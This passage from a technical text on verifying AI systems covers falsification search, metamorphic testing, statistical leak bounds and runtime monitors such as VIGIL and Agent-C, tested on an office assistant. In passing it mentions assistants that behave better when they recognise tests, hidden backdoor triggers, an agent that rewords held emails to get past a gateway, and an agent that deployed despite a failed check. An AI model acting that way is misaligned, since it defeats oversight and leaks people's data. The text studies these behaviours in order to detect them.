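\rho_t(\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho_{t'}(\varphi)
\end{aligned}$$

"Not" reverses the sign of the robustness value. "And" takes the smaller value, because one broken part is enough to break the whole. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period it covers, and "eventually" takes the highest. The value of "if $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$" is the larger of $-\rho_t(\varphi_1)$ and $\rho_t(\varphi_2)$. Under the earlier rule, outgoing mail above 50 a minute must fall below 10 within two minutes. Suppose the rate reaches 70 and gets no lower than 12 in the next two minutes. The "if" part contributes $50-70=-20$ and the "then" part $10-12=-2$. The larger is −2, so the run breaks the rule. A value of exactly zero doesn't determine whether a rule holds. At a distance of 5 metres,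 "at least 5" is true and "more than 5" is false, but both have robustness 0.

Because the rule for "and" takes the minimum of the margins, the robustness value depends on the units in which they are measured. Suppose a car must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and stay within 2 metres of the centre line. At 60 degrees and half a metre, the margins are 30 and 1.5, so the robustness value is 1.5 and reflects only the distance. If the engineer measures angles in radians, the angle's margin becomes 0.52, and the value reflects only the angle. The same runs break the rule in either unit, but the unit determines whether a search that follows the value works on the distance or the angle.

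### The search loop

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe a standard version of the search, based on a method called simulated annealing:

1. Pick an input at random from the permitted range.
2. Run the system on it and compute the robustness value of the trace.
3. If the value is negative, stop and report the input.
4. Otherwise, change the input a little, run the system again and stop if the new value is negative.
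5. If the new value is lower than the old one, continue from the new input. If it is higher by $\Delta$, continue from the new input anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a fixed number of times, lowering $T$ as the search proceeds. Then start again from a new random input, until the budget of time or runs is used up.

The number $T$ is called the temperature. Suppose the search has a flight with value 1 and tries another with value 1.5. At a temperature of 1 it moves to the worse flight with probability 0.61, and at a temperature of 0.1 with probability 0.007. Early on, moving to worse flights helps the search leave dead ends, such as a flight in which the drones pass at 6 metres and every small change takes them further apart. The search needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works even if nobody can interpret the controller.

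### Experiments with AI controllers

Running the controller can take up most of the search time. Shi and colleagues timed an established tool, PSY-TaLiRo, on a simulated car with the heading and distance limits described above. Over 50 trials, the neural network that steered the car accounted for 79 per cent of the running time.

Their own tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a cheap imitation during the search. For this car the imitation is a single line of code. With $\eta$ for the heading angle and $d$ for the distance from the centre line, it is roughly

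$$\text{steering}=0.207\,\eta-0.313\,d-0.272.$$

Synthify finds the three numbers by varying them at random and shifting them towards the variations that best match the network's output. When the search finds a violation with the imitation, Synthify repeats the run with the real network. If the real network keeps the car safe, the violation was spurious, and Synthify uses it to correct the imitation. This happened about twice per experiment on average.

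Synthify also handles limits joined by "and" differently, by working on one at a time. Nine times in ten it picks the limit at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the lowest robustness value so far. The car's rule has four limits, one on each side for both the angle and the distance. PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only the two angle limits in its 50 trials.

Shi and colleagues compared the tools on eight simulated systems and repeated each experiment ten times. The averages were:

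| Measure | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 50 trials that found a violation | 54.5% | 100% |
| Violations found in 10 minutes | 42.2 | 330.2 |
| Time to find one violation (five systems) | 33.2 s | 2.6 s |
| Share of a rule's limits that some run broke | 35.3% | 83.9% |

The times cover only the five systems on which PSY-TaLiRo found a violation. On the other three (a pendulum, a lane-keeping system and a line of eight cars), it found none in 500 trials each, while Synthify found one in every trial. An engineer using only PSY-TaLiRo might have thought those three controllers were safe.

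Speed doesn't fully explain the difference. Without the imitation, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7 per cent for the same number of trials. Perhaps a linear controller reacts more smoothly to small changes in the input, which would make it easier to find changes that bring a run closer to breaking the constraint.

Shi and colleagues also left out seven of their 15 initial systems, which had never broken their rules in earlier experiments. This favours success in the comparison, and the results don't show how well Synthify works when violations are very rare. The networks were small, with at most 1,200 neurons in the main experiments, and their inputs were short lists of numbers. Shi and colleagues name images and video as the main obstacle to extending the method, because a linear imitation would need far too many coefficients.

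Researchers compare falsification tools in a regular competition, ARCH-COMP. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses benchmarks from the 2025 edition, then the latest, and describes its protocol. Each tool gets 10 independent runs per rule, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers report how many runs found a violation and how many simulations this took. They count simulations rather than seconds because simulating a physical system takes a lot of computation.

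*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that the tools in the 2024 results had nearly the same success rates but needed very different numbers of simulations. Most of them missed the violations in F16, a fighter-jet benchmark, and AFC33, a fuel-control benchmark. One of the paper's own methods found violations in both.

### Why an office agent is harder to search

A search has much less information to guide it when testing the office assistant, because the inputs are emails and documents, and a "small change" to text has no obvious definition. Replacing one word in a customer's message may make no difference, or it may change everything the agent does next.

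C1 also lacks a distance, because each of its predicates is either true or false. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as −1, the definitions above give every compliant run the value 1 and every violation the value −1. Even after a thousand compliant runs, these values give the search no basis for choosing one request over another.

The company can create a slope artificially. One of the earlier definitions flags a message that contains at least two fields of a customer's record. A run's score can be 1.5 minus the number of fields in its worst unapproved external email, so 0, 1 or 2 fields score 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5, and no run scores zero. The search can now build on a request that got one field out. But a search that follows a proxy mostly finds violations that the proxy can measure. Here, the score does not steer the search toward a request that leads the agent to mention "the baker in Mill Lane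 whose card failed twice", because that description contains no field.

Randomness makes leaks harder to find. Suppose a request leads to a leak one time in 20. A search that tries it once will discard it 95 per cent of the time, and even 20 tries have a 36 per cent chance of showing no leak. The search therefore has to divide its runs between new requests and repeats of old ones. (Supporting a claim about the *probability* of a leak requires a separate calculation of the number of runs.) One leak still refutes C1, however rare it is, but the company should keep the full trace because the same request will probably cause no leak the next time.

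### Sampling the branches of a household robot

To account for randomness, Zhan and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times in the SENTINEL experiments with simulated physics. They placed hazards, such as a lit candle near towels, in 211 household scenes. They then merged the runs into a tree and checked the safety rules on it, as described for CTL, and the check returned the path that led to each violation. Merging also saves time because the opening steps that runs share are checked only once. For 100 runs, checking took 0.8 seconds on the tree and 18 seconds run by run.

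Simulating an agent's actions can reveal violations that don't show in its plan. One agent planned to pick up a wine bottle and open a cabinet. In the simulation, it opened an overhead cabinet while holding the bottle, and the bottle hit the cabinet.

An agent based on GPT-5.5 broke no rule in 67.3 per cent of its runs, and finished the task without breaking a rule in 51.7 per cent. The second figure was the highest of any agent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, given text descriptions of the scenes, it was 15.2 per cent. Gemma 3 27B had the highest share of runs without a violation, 77.3 per cent, but finished only 30.5 per cent of its tasks. It was probably safe in part because it got so little done. No search for violations of prohibitions detects a failure to do the task, so testers also need to report whether the agent did its job.

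Zhan and colleagues also used the violations to improve an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7, which received up to three rounds of feedback. Feedback consisting of paths that broke a rule increased safe runs by 10.8 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for feedback from a language model acting as a judge. In nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe runs, the judge had either missed the problem or misidentified it.

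Zhan and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a formal guarantee, which matters a good deal with only five attempts per task. If an agent takes an unsafe branch one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five independent attempts all miss it. They also doubt that the usual statistical guarantees would apply to a larger sample. Those guarantees assume independent samples from one fixed random process, but an agent's behaviour changes with its prompt, sampling settings and the model version its provider is running.

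### Testing rules that compare runs

To search for a violation of C2, a program has to produce pairs of runs. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, presents a language called Nomos for rules of this kind. A Nomos rule takes an input, derives a second one from it, runs the model on both and states how the outputs must be related. If the company supplied the functions `changeRecord` and `unapprovedMail`, C2 could look like this:

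```
input x1;
var x2 := changeRecord(x1);
output m1;
output m2;
{
  rs = randInt(0, MAX_INT)
  m1 = unapprovedMail(x1, rs)
  m2 = unapprovedMail(x2, rs)
}
ensures m1 == m2;
```

Here `x1` is a task with the customer's record, and `x2` is the same task with a different record. The agent carries out both, and the unapproved mail it sends must be identical. Nomos translates the rule into a program that generates and checks thousands of such pairs. Knowing what a language model should write is usually the hard part of testing it, but this test only requires knowing that changing the record should not change that mail.

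The number `rs` fixes the random choices, so that the two runs don't differ by chance alone. Enişer does the same for a simulated lunar lander with unreliable engines. One rule requires that lowering the ground, which gives the lander more time, never reduces the number of successful landings. Each test plays ten games from each of the two starting positions, using the same ten random numbers for both, and compares the totals. The company could do this only if its model's provider lets it fix the random numbers. Otherwise it would have to compare how often each email occurs.

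Enişer wrote 32 rules for models trained on seven datasets, and ran 5,000 tests of each rule with each of ten random seeds. The tests found violations of 26 rules. How common they were varied enormously:

- A model that recognises handwritten digits got a blurred image right and the sharp original wrong in about 16 of 5,000 tests.
- Adding complaints to a hotel review made a model's verdict more positive in about 795 of 5,000.
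- Raising the ground beneath the lunar lander, which should make landing harder, *increased* its successes in about 3,330 of 5,000.

The last figure is so high that the rule itself deserves a second look. Perhaps higher ground isn't always harder for this particular lander.

Of the six rules that no test broke, four concerned features that almost never affected the models' output. A model that ignores a person's job will never respond to it in the wrong direction. Similarly, an assistant that never opens customer records would pass the test for C2, but the company would learn nothing about how the assistant behaves when it does open them.

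Comparing runs also helps to distinguish a system's faults from unavoidable failures. A search that controls the traffic around a car will eventually find a crash that no driver could have avoided. But if the lunar lander succeeds from a harder starting position and crashes from an easier one, the crash was avoidable.

Enişer uses the same idea to test models that translate computer code. The rule "if the original program compiles, so does the translation" can fail because the target language lacks some library, not because the model made a mistake. Enişer therefore renames a parameter in the original, which doesn't change what the program does, and requires that either both translations compile or neither does. Tests of 38 rules on four translation models found thousands of violations.

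Nomos draws its test inputs at random from existing data or from another tool, and it doesn't use one result to choose the next input. That was enough for these models, but it would be slow to find a leak that depends on an unusual request. Enişer suggests combining the language with better input generators.

### What a failed search shows

If the company searches for a month and finds no violation of C1, how much this establishes depends on the method. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee each would give. The examples in the last column are invented.

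| Level | Method | Example from the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The vendor says that the assistant is safe |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Staff spend an afternoon trying to trick it |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every vendor's assistant gets the same 500 trick emails |
| 3 | Test templates with random contents | "Please send [customer]'s [field] to [outsider]" |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, which uses each response to choose the next input | A program rewrites requests that nearly worked |
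| 5 | White-box fuzzing, which also uses internal states | The program also tracks activity inside the model |
| 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A generator that could produce any possible email |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | The generator starts where the model's internals suggest trouble |
| 8 | As 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered | The company knows what share of possible inputs is left |
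| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | A proof about the mail gateway |
| 10 | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same proof on two pages |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require level 8 or higher. They regard level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could follow. By these definitions, Nomos is at level 3 and Synthify at level 4.

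The ladder ranks guarantees, not how many violations each tool finds. A guarantee about an endless search is very weak evidence of what a search will find in a month. PSY-TaLiRo keeps restarting from random inputs, so in the long run it would come arbitrarily close to every permitted input, which is nearly the level 6 guarantee. But it found no violations in 500 trials on the pendulum, where violations were plentiful.

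Some failures could escape even a very good search. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that somebody could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A system might also behave differently when it recognises features that occur only in tests.

A failed search can amount to a proof if somebody can limit how quickly the robustness value changes. Suppose that in the drone simulation only the wind varies, from 0 to 50 kilometres per hour, and an engineer has shown that each extra kilometre per hour changes the closest distance by at most 0.2 metres. Testing at every 5 kilometres per hour takes 11 runs, and no possible wind speed is more than 2.5 from a tested one. If the lowest robustness value in the 11 runs is 1, the value at any other wind speed is at least

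$$1-2.5\times0.2=0.5,$$

so the drones satisfy the rule in every permitted wind, as far as the simulator is accurate. The method gets expensive quickly, since the same grid over ten varying inputs would need $11^{10}$ runs, or about 26 billion.

Nobody has a comparable limit on how much the office assistant's behaviour can change when one word of an email changes, so runs without a leak prove nothing about untested emails. The company could still test how good its search is by secretly setting the gateway in a test environment to release unapproved mail to one outside address, then counting how many runs the search needs to find the fault. If the search misses it, the failure to find other violations is very weak evidence that there are none. Finding it would give the company some evidence that the search can detect faults of that kind, though a leak through an unusual request might be much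 harder to find.

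## Testing limits on the probability of harm

C4 allows a leak in at most 1 task in 10,000. A test refutes it only if the assistant causes more leaks than an assistant within the limit plausibly would by chance. The test also has to use ordinary tasks, because a directed search picks requests that seem likely to cause a leak, and its success rate doesn't estimate how often the assistant leaks in normal use.

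### How many leaks are too many

Suppose the company records 10,000 ordinary tasks, and the assistant's true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst that C4 allows. If the tasks are independent, the number of leaks $X$ follows a binomial distribution. For rare events this is very close to a Poisson distribution with the same mean, here 1:

$$\Pr(X=k)\approx\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 leaks are about 36.8, 36.8, 18.4 and 6.1 per cent. The chance of three or more is therefore about 8.0 per cent, and the chance of four or more is about 1.9 per cent. By convention, a result refutes a claim "at the 5 per cent level" if a result at least that extreme would have a chance below 5 per cent were the claim true. Four leaks therefore refute C4 at that level, but three do not.

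This test can easily miss a violation of the limit. The agent that tries again half the time after a hold leaks at a rate of 0.00016, well above the limit, but it has only an 8 per cent chance of reaching the threshold of four leaks in 10,000 tasks. With 100,000 tasks the threshold is 16 leaks, and the test still misses this agent nearly half the time.

### How many clean tasks are enough

If the leak rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ tasks in a row without a leak is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

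$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. For C4, $3/n$ has to be at most 1 in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 clean tasks, or three months' work at 10,000 tasks a month. If one leak occurs, the company needs about 47,400 tasks for the same bound, and if two occur, it needs about 63,000.

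The 95 per cent means that an assistant with a true rate above the bound would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser standard when they suggest that a million safe miles show a failure rate "probably" below one in a million. A car with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time. For a million miles without a failure, the 95 per cent bound is three in a million.

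### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The company will probably look at the leak count before the 10,000 tasks are finished. If it repeats the ordinary 5 per cent test after every task, an assistant exactly at the limit has about an 11 per cent chance of failing at some point in the first 10,000 tasks, and this chance keeps growing if testing continues.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allow for repeated looks. One version compares the limit with a higher rate, say 3 in 10,000. After $k$ leaks in $n$ tasks, the higher rate makes the record more likely than the limit does by a factor of

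$$\Lambda\approx3^k\,e^{-0.0002\,n}.$$

Each leak triples $\Lambda$, and each clean task lowers it slightly. If the assistant satisfies C4, the chance that $\Lambda$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could make money on average by stopping at £20.

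The company can check after every task and stop when $\Lambda$ reaches 20. It reaches 20 if the third leak comes within the first 1,500 tasks, the fourth within about 7,000 or the fifth within about 12,500. A fourth leak at task 9,000 would refute C4 in the fixed test but not in this one, because a test that allows early stopping requires stronger evidence.

This test needs far fewer tasks than the fixed test when the assistant leaks often. The agent that rewords a held message for up to 100 attempts leaks about once in 150 tasks, so this test would usually catch it after a few hundred tasks. The test has little advantage when the assistant rarely leaks. To support C4, the company can compare the limit with a lower rate, such as 1 in 100,000. With no leaks, the test then needs about 33,300 tasks, slightly more than the fixed test, and each leak adds another 25,600.

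### Rare catastrophes

The number of clean tasks needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm. A limit of one catastrophe in a billion tasks requires 3 billion clean tasks, which would take the company 25,000 years.

Engineers have met this difficulty before in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour mission is one in a billion. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000. They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

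Systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 1.3 years. A company could also speed up the testing of an office assistant by running many copies at once, but 3 billion tasks at a penny each would cost £30 million, and a person or program would still have to determine whether each one caused harm. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that science can justify only relatively modest reliability claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

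Automated cars raise the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

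That is the best case, because real fleets will have some fatal crashes. If the true rate $\lambda$ is a little below the limit $\lambda_0$, the distance required is roughly

$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence and 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance that the test succeeds. For cars 20 per cent safer than human drivers, this comes to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For cars 5 per cent safer, it is 215 billion. The human benchmark moves as well, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

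In the earlier probabilistic model, an assistant that gives up after a hold leaks at a rate of 0.00008, which is 20 per cent below C4's limit. By the formula, showing that the rate is below the limit would take about 1.2 million tasks, or ten years of the office's work. It's much quicker to test the filter alone. Only 2 tasks in 100 produce a message that would leak unless the filter stopped it, so 1.2 million tasks contain about 25,000 such messages, and the company could run 25,000 test messages through the filter in a day. This works only if the figure of 2 in 100 is right and the test messages resemble what the agent writes.

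Ten years after the RAND report, the largest driverless record is still too short to show whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, reports a 68 per cent lower rate of crash involvement. Improvements this large take far fewer miles to establish than the 20 per cent in the RAND example. But Waymo publishes no comparison for fatal crashes alone, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

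### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the assistant handles tasks in batches of ten that share an attachment, and a bad attachment makes all ten leak. An assistant exactly at C4's limit has one bad batch in 10,000. Thirty thousand clean tasks are only 3,000 independent batches, and this assistant has a 74 per cent chance of completing them without a leak, instead of 5 per cent. The company should count batches, so it needs 30,000 clean batches, or 300,000 clean tasks.

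Conditions also have to stay the same. If the provider updates the model every month, each version completes only 10,000 tasks before it's replaced, and the best possible bound for any version is 3 in 10,000. Waymo has a similar problem and mostly pools miles from different software and hardware versions, since splitting them would reduce statistical power. Pooling seems reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety, but the pooled data is weaker evidence about the current version.

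The surroundings change too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to sharing the road with them. The researchers think developers should expect such changes, because powerful AI will itself create situations nobody has seen before.

An adversary may be able to cause leaks reliably even when the average leak rate is low. Suppose an odd phrase in an incoming email always causes a leak, and one ordinary task in a million contains it. The phrase then causes leaks at only a hundredth of the rate that C4 allows, and 30,000 test tasks have a 97 per cent chance of never including it. Anyone who discovers the phrase can cause a leak whenever they want by emailing it.

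If the assistant recognises tests and behaves better in them, more tests give a tighter bound on its leak rate in tests, not in live use. The company can sample live tasks instead, provided the assistant can't tell which ones reviewers will check. If reviewers notice only half the leaks, finding none in 30,000 tasks supports a limit of 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

### Comparing the outputs of a random agent

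Randomness also turns C2 into a question about frequencies, because even two runs with the same record may send different emails. The question is whether the record changes the *probabilities* of the emails. Write $P_r(S)$ for the probability that the outgoing mail belongs to some set $S$ when the record is $r$ and all other inputs are fixed. C2 becomes

$$P_r(S)=P_{r'}(S)\quad\text{for all records } r,r' \text{ and all sets } S.$$

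Suppose the company runs one task 1,000 times with the record of a customer in arrears and 1,000 times with the record of a customer who has paid. The phrase "payment plan" appears in 30 emails from the first group and 10 from the second. If C2 held, each of the 40 emails would be equally likely to come from either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2 per cent of the time. This is good evidence against C2 if the company chose the phrase in advance. If it tried 1,000 phrases and reported the one with the most uneven split, it should expect to find a split like this by chance even if C2 held.

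Sometimes one email is nearly enough to show that a customer's record influenced what the assistant wrote. If the assistant has the record and writes the customer's eight-digit account number, which it could otherwise only guess, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 100 million. Subtle influences are much harder to rule out. It takes about 19,000 runs with each record to measure, to within one percentage point, the difference in how often a common phrase appears. No number of runs can show that the difference is exactly zero, so the company has to decide how large a difference it will tolerate.

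The rule becomes stricter if it compares single pairs of runs with the random numbers fixed, because changing the record might change which email a given random number produces without changing the probability of any email.

### Limits calculated from a world model

Some limits would need impractically large samples to test. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British government research programme, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which combines C4 with C5. Suppose 1 per cent of customers get into financial difficulty anyway. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 1 in 10,000 customers would need about 12 million customers in each of two groups.

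A verifier could instead calculate the bound from a world model. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks planned by language-model agents, so for such agents this is still a hope. Even a perfect proof would need the earlier discount for modelling errors, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ for an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ per step over $n$ steps. An error rate of 0.001, which left about 90 per cent after 100 steps, leaves much less after 1,000:

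$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37.$$

If the verifier has proved only that the chance of a leak in the model is at most $\delta$, the bound for the real world is $\delta+1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

Multiplying the factors also requires $\varepsilon$ to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If $\varepsilon$ limits only each step's overall chance of error, then in the worst case every error occurs in a different run, and the guarantee is $1-n\varepsilon$, which is zero in this example.

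Somebody also has to establish $\varepsilon$, which would have to be about 1 in 10 million for C4 and a task of 1,000 steps. By the "3 divided by $n$" rule, this takes 30 million correct predictions in a row, the number of steps in 30,000 tasks. Testing the model on the assistant's own tasks therefore takes no less effort than counting leaks. The model saves effort only if the company can test it on other data, such as years of old correspondence, or use it for several agents and constraints.

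### When nobody can give the model a probability

To justify a figure for $\varepsilon$, people must be able to say how likely the model is to be wrong, and often they can't. Researchers call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Researchers represent Knightian uncertainty by a set of models, without assigning a probability to each model.

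Suppose the company doesn't know how often its agent will try again after the gateway holds a message. If the agent never does, the chance of a leak is 0.00008 per task, and if it does so half the time, 0.00016. A Bayesian would put probabilities on these two models. With 80 per cent on "never", the average is

$$0.8\times0.00008+0.2\times0.00016=0.000096,$$

which satisfies C4. With Knightian uncertainty, the company has no basis for the 80 per cent, so the verifier takes the highest value over the set $\mathcal M$ of models:

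$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M}P_M(\mathit{leak})=0.00016.$$

C4 now fails. To bring the worst case just within the limit, the company would need to establish that the agent tries again at most 20 per cent of the time.

The two approaches can be combined, with probabilities where there is evidence for them and sets elsewhere. Ammann's programme aims to build a modelling framework that supports both. Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking every behaviour in a set of possible human behaviours, which applies the worst-case approach to people.

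A worst-case bound holds whichever model in the set is correct, but it guarantees nothing if the correct model isn't in the set. The company can reduce that risk by adding models, though each addition can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged. The highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models is for specifications that hold in every possible world. No useful limit on what recipients do with the company's mail could meet that standard, because in some possible world every accountant publishes every email. A limit on what the gateway releases might still meet it, because what the gateway releases doesn't depend on the recipients.

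## Checking constraints while an AI agent runs

A monitor checks a constraint during a run, while there is still time to prevent a violation. C1 suits this kind of check because the forbidden event happens at a definite moment, when the email leaves the company.

### One email from proposal to verdict

Suppose the agent has drafted a message about customer 4417 to an outside accountant, and the approver has accepted it. The agent then changes two lines and tries to send the new version. A monitor for C1 would handle this as follows:

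1. The agent proposes a tool call, `send_email`, with the new text and the accountant's address. The program that runs the tools holds the call, so nothing has left yet.
2. The monitor records the proposal as an event, with the name of the action and each argument.
3. It evaluates the predicates. The address is external, and the filter flags the text as customer data.
4. It looks through the earlier events for an approval of this text and these recipients, and finds only an approval of the old draft.
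5. It must now allow the call, block it or pass it to a person. C1 rules out allowing it.

If the monitor blocks the call, it returns an error message, and the agent can request approval or give up. The monitor could instead put the email in the approver's queue. If the approver accepts, the email has the required approval and can go out without breaking C1.

The log must not record a blocked proposal as a sent email, or it will show violations that never happened. Nothing relevant may change between the check and the sending, either. If the approver withdraws approval in that half-second, the email goes out without valid approval. Kamath and colleagues assume for Agent-C that no other process changes the tools' data. In an office where several people use the same database, the company would have to ensure this, perhaps by locking a record during the check.

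### VIGIL: a solver query over the log

VIGIL carries out step 4 with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It first turns the log into facts. In the example, event 4 approves message $m_1$, and event 6 is the proposal to send message $m_2$. Li and colleagues treat the list of facts as complete, so whatever is absent from it did not happen. VIGIL then writes C1 as one condition per event. With $\mathit{send}$ short for sending customer data outside the company, the condition for event 6 is

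$$\mathit{send}(e_6)\;\rightarrow\;\bigvee_{i<6}\big(\mathit{approve}(e_i)\wedge\mathit{message}(e_i)=\mathit{message}(e_6)\big).$$

The large $\vee$ means "for at least one of these events". The facts make the left side true and every alternative on the right false, so the condition contradicts the facts. The solver returns the contradiction and a smallest set of conditions that produces it. Here that set contains only the condition for event 6, which identifies the call to block. The operator's software can then stop the run, ask a person, or restore the last checkpoint and let the agent replan.

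Before the solver runs, VIGIL uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to translate written rules into formulas. The model may use only the actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. The solver's verdict is reproducible, but a mistake in the translation can make it wrong. In one false alarm, the written rule covered bulk changes to a calendar, but the formula left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

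Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, which they labelled themselves. In 72 of these, the agent broke a rule in the instructions for one of its tools. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent (which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls) and with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge that reads the whole run. The figures are their own:

| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 harmless runs) |
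|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Many of these violations depend on the order of events or on whether two steps used the same file, and VIGIL was built to detect such patterns. Its lead almost disappears on two other benchmarks, where a single action is usually enough to identify the violation. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, VIGIL scores 94.2 and the judge 94.1 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. On SafeAgentBench, a test of household agents, VIGIL scores 96.3 and AgentSpec 96.0.

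False alarms matter more in an office than in the test, because nearly half of the test runs contained a violation. If an office had 10,000 runs a month and 200 of them broke a rule, VIGIL would catch about 192 of the violations and raise 980 false alarms at the same error rates, so five alarms in six would be false. The share of false alarms may be much lower for a simple, hand-written rule like C1. When Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published tool packages, they confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. In one confirmed case, the agent had instructions to stop if a Databricks program was missing or out of date, but it issued deployment commands after the version check failed.

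VIGIL added an average of 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 for the translation and 0.27 for the solver. A company that writes its formulas in advance would avoid most of this delay. The experiments measure only detection, so they don't show whether an agent still finishes its work after VIGIL blocks a call.

### Agent-C: constraining what the model generates

Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the language model is still generating the call. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and has a probability for each possible next token. With a model whose probabilities are available, Agent-C would treat the edited email like this:

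1. The model generates the tool name, `send_email`, and then the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C discards that argument alone.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rule mentions, which report that the message is external and contains customer data.
3. It adds the call to the trace, translates the trace into first-order logic, and asks a solver whether any continuation satisfies the rule. No later event can put an approval *before* this email, so the answer is no.
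4. It discards the call back to the tool name, and the model chooses again with a penalty on the rejected choice. It may now generate `request_approval`.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message into the run, and the model reads it before generating its next call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and Agent-C allows another call, the longer trace is also compliant, meaning that some continuation of it still satisfies the rules. When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C also checks whether the run may end there or a required action is still missing.

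Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal all its token probabilities. Without them, Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt the model again. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, prompting again instead of using the probabilities lowered the share of retail tasks completed within the policy from 42.1 to 36.5 per cent and raised the number of discarded tokens per model call from 18 to 257.

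For their main tests, they used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and a written policy says what the agent may do. Besides AgentSpec, they compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each action against the policy in English. All the figures are their own averages over three trials:

| Agent | Retail: kept to policy | Retail: kept to policy and finished | Airline: kept to policy | Airline: kept to policy and finished |
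|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

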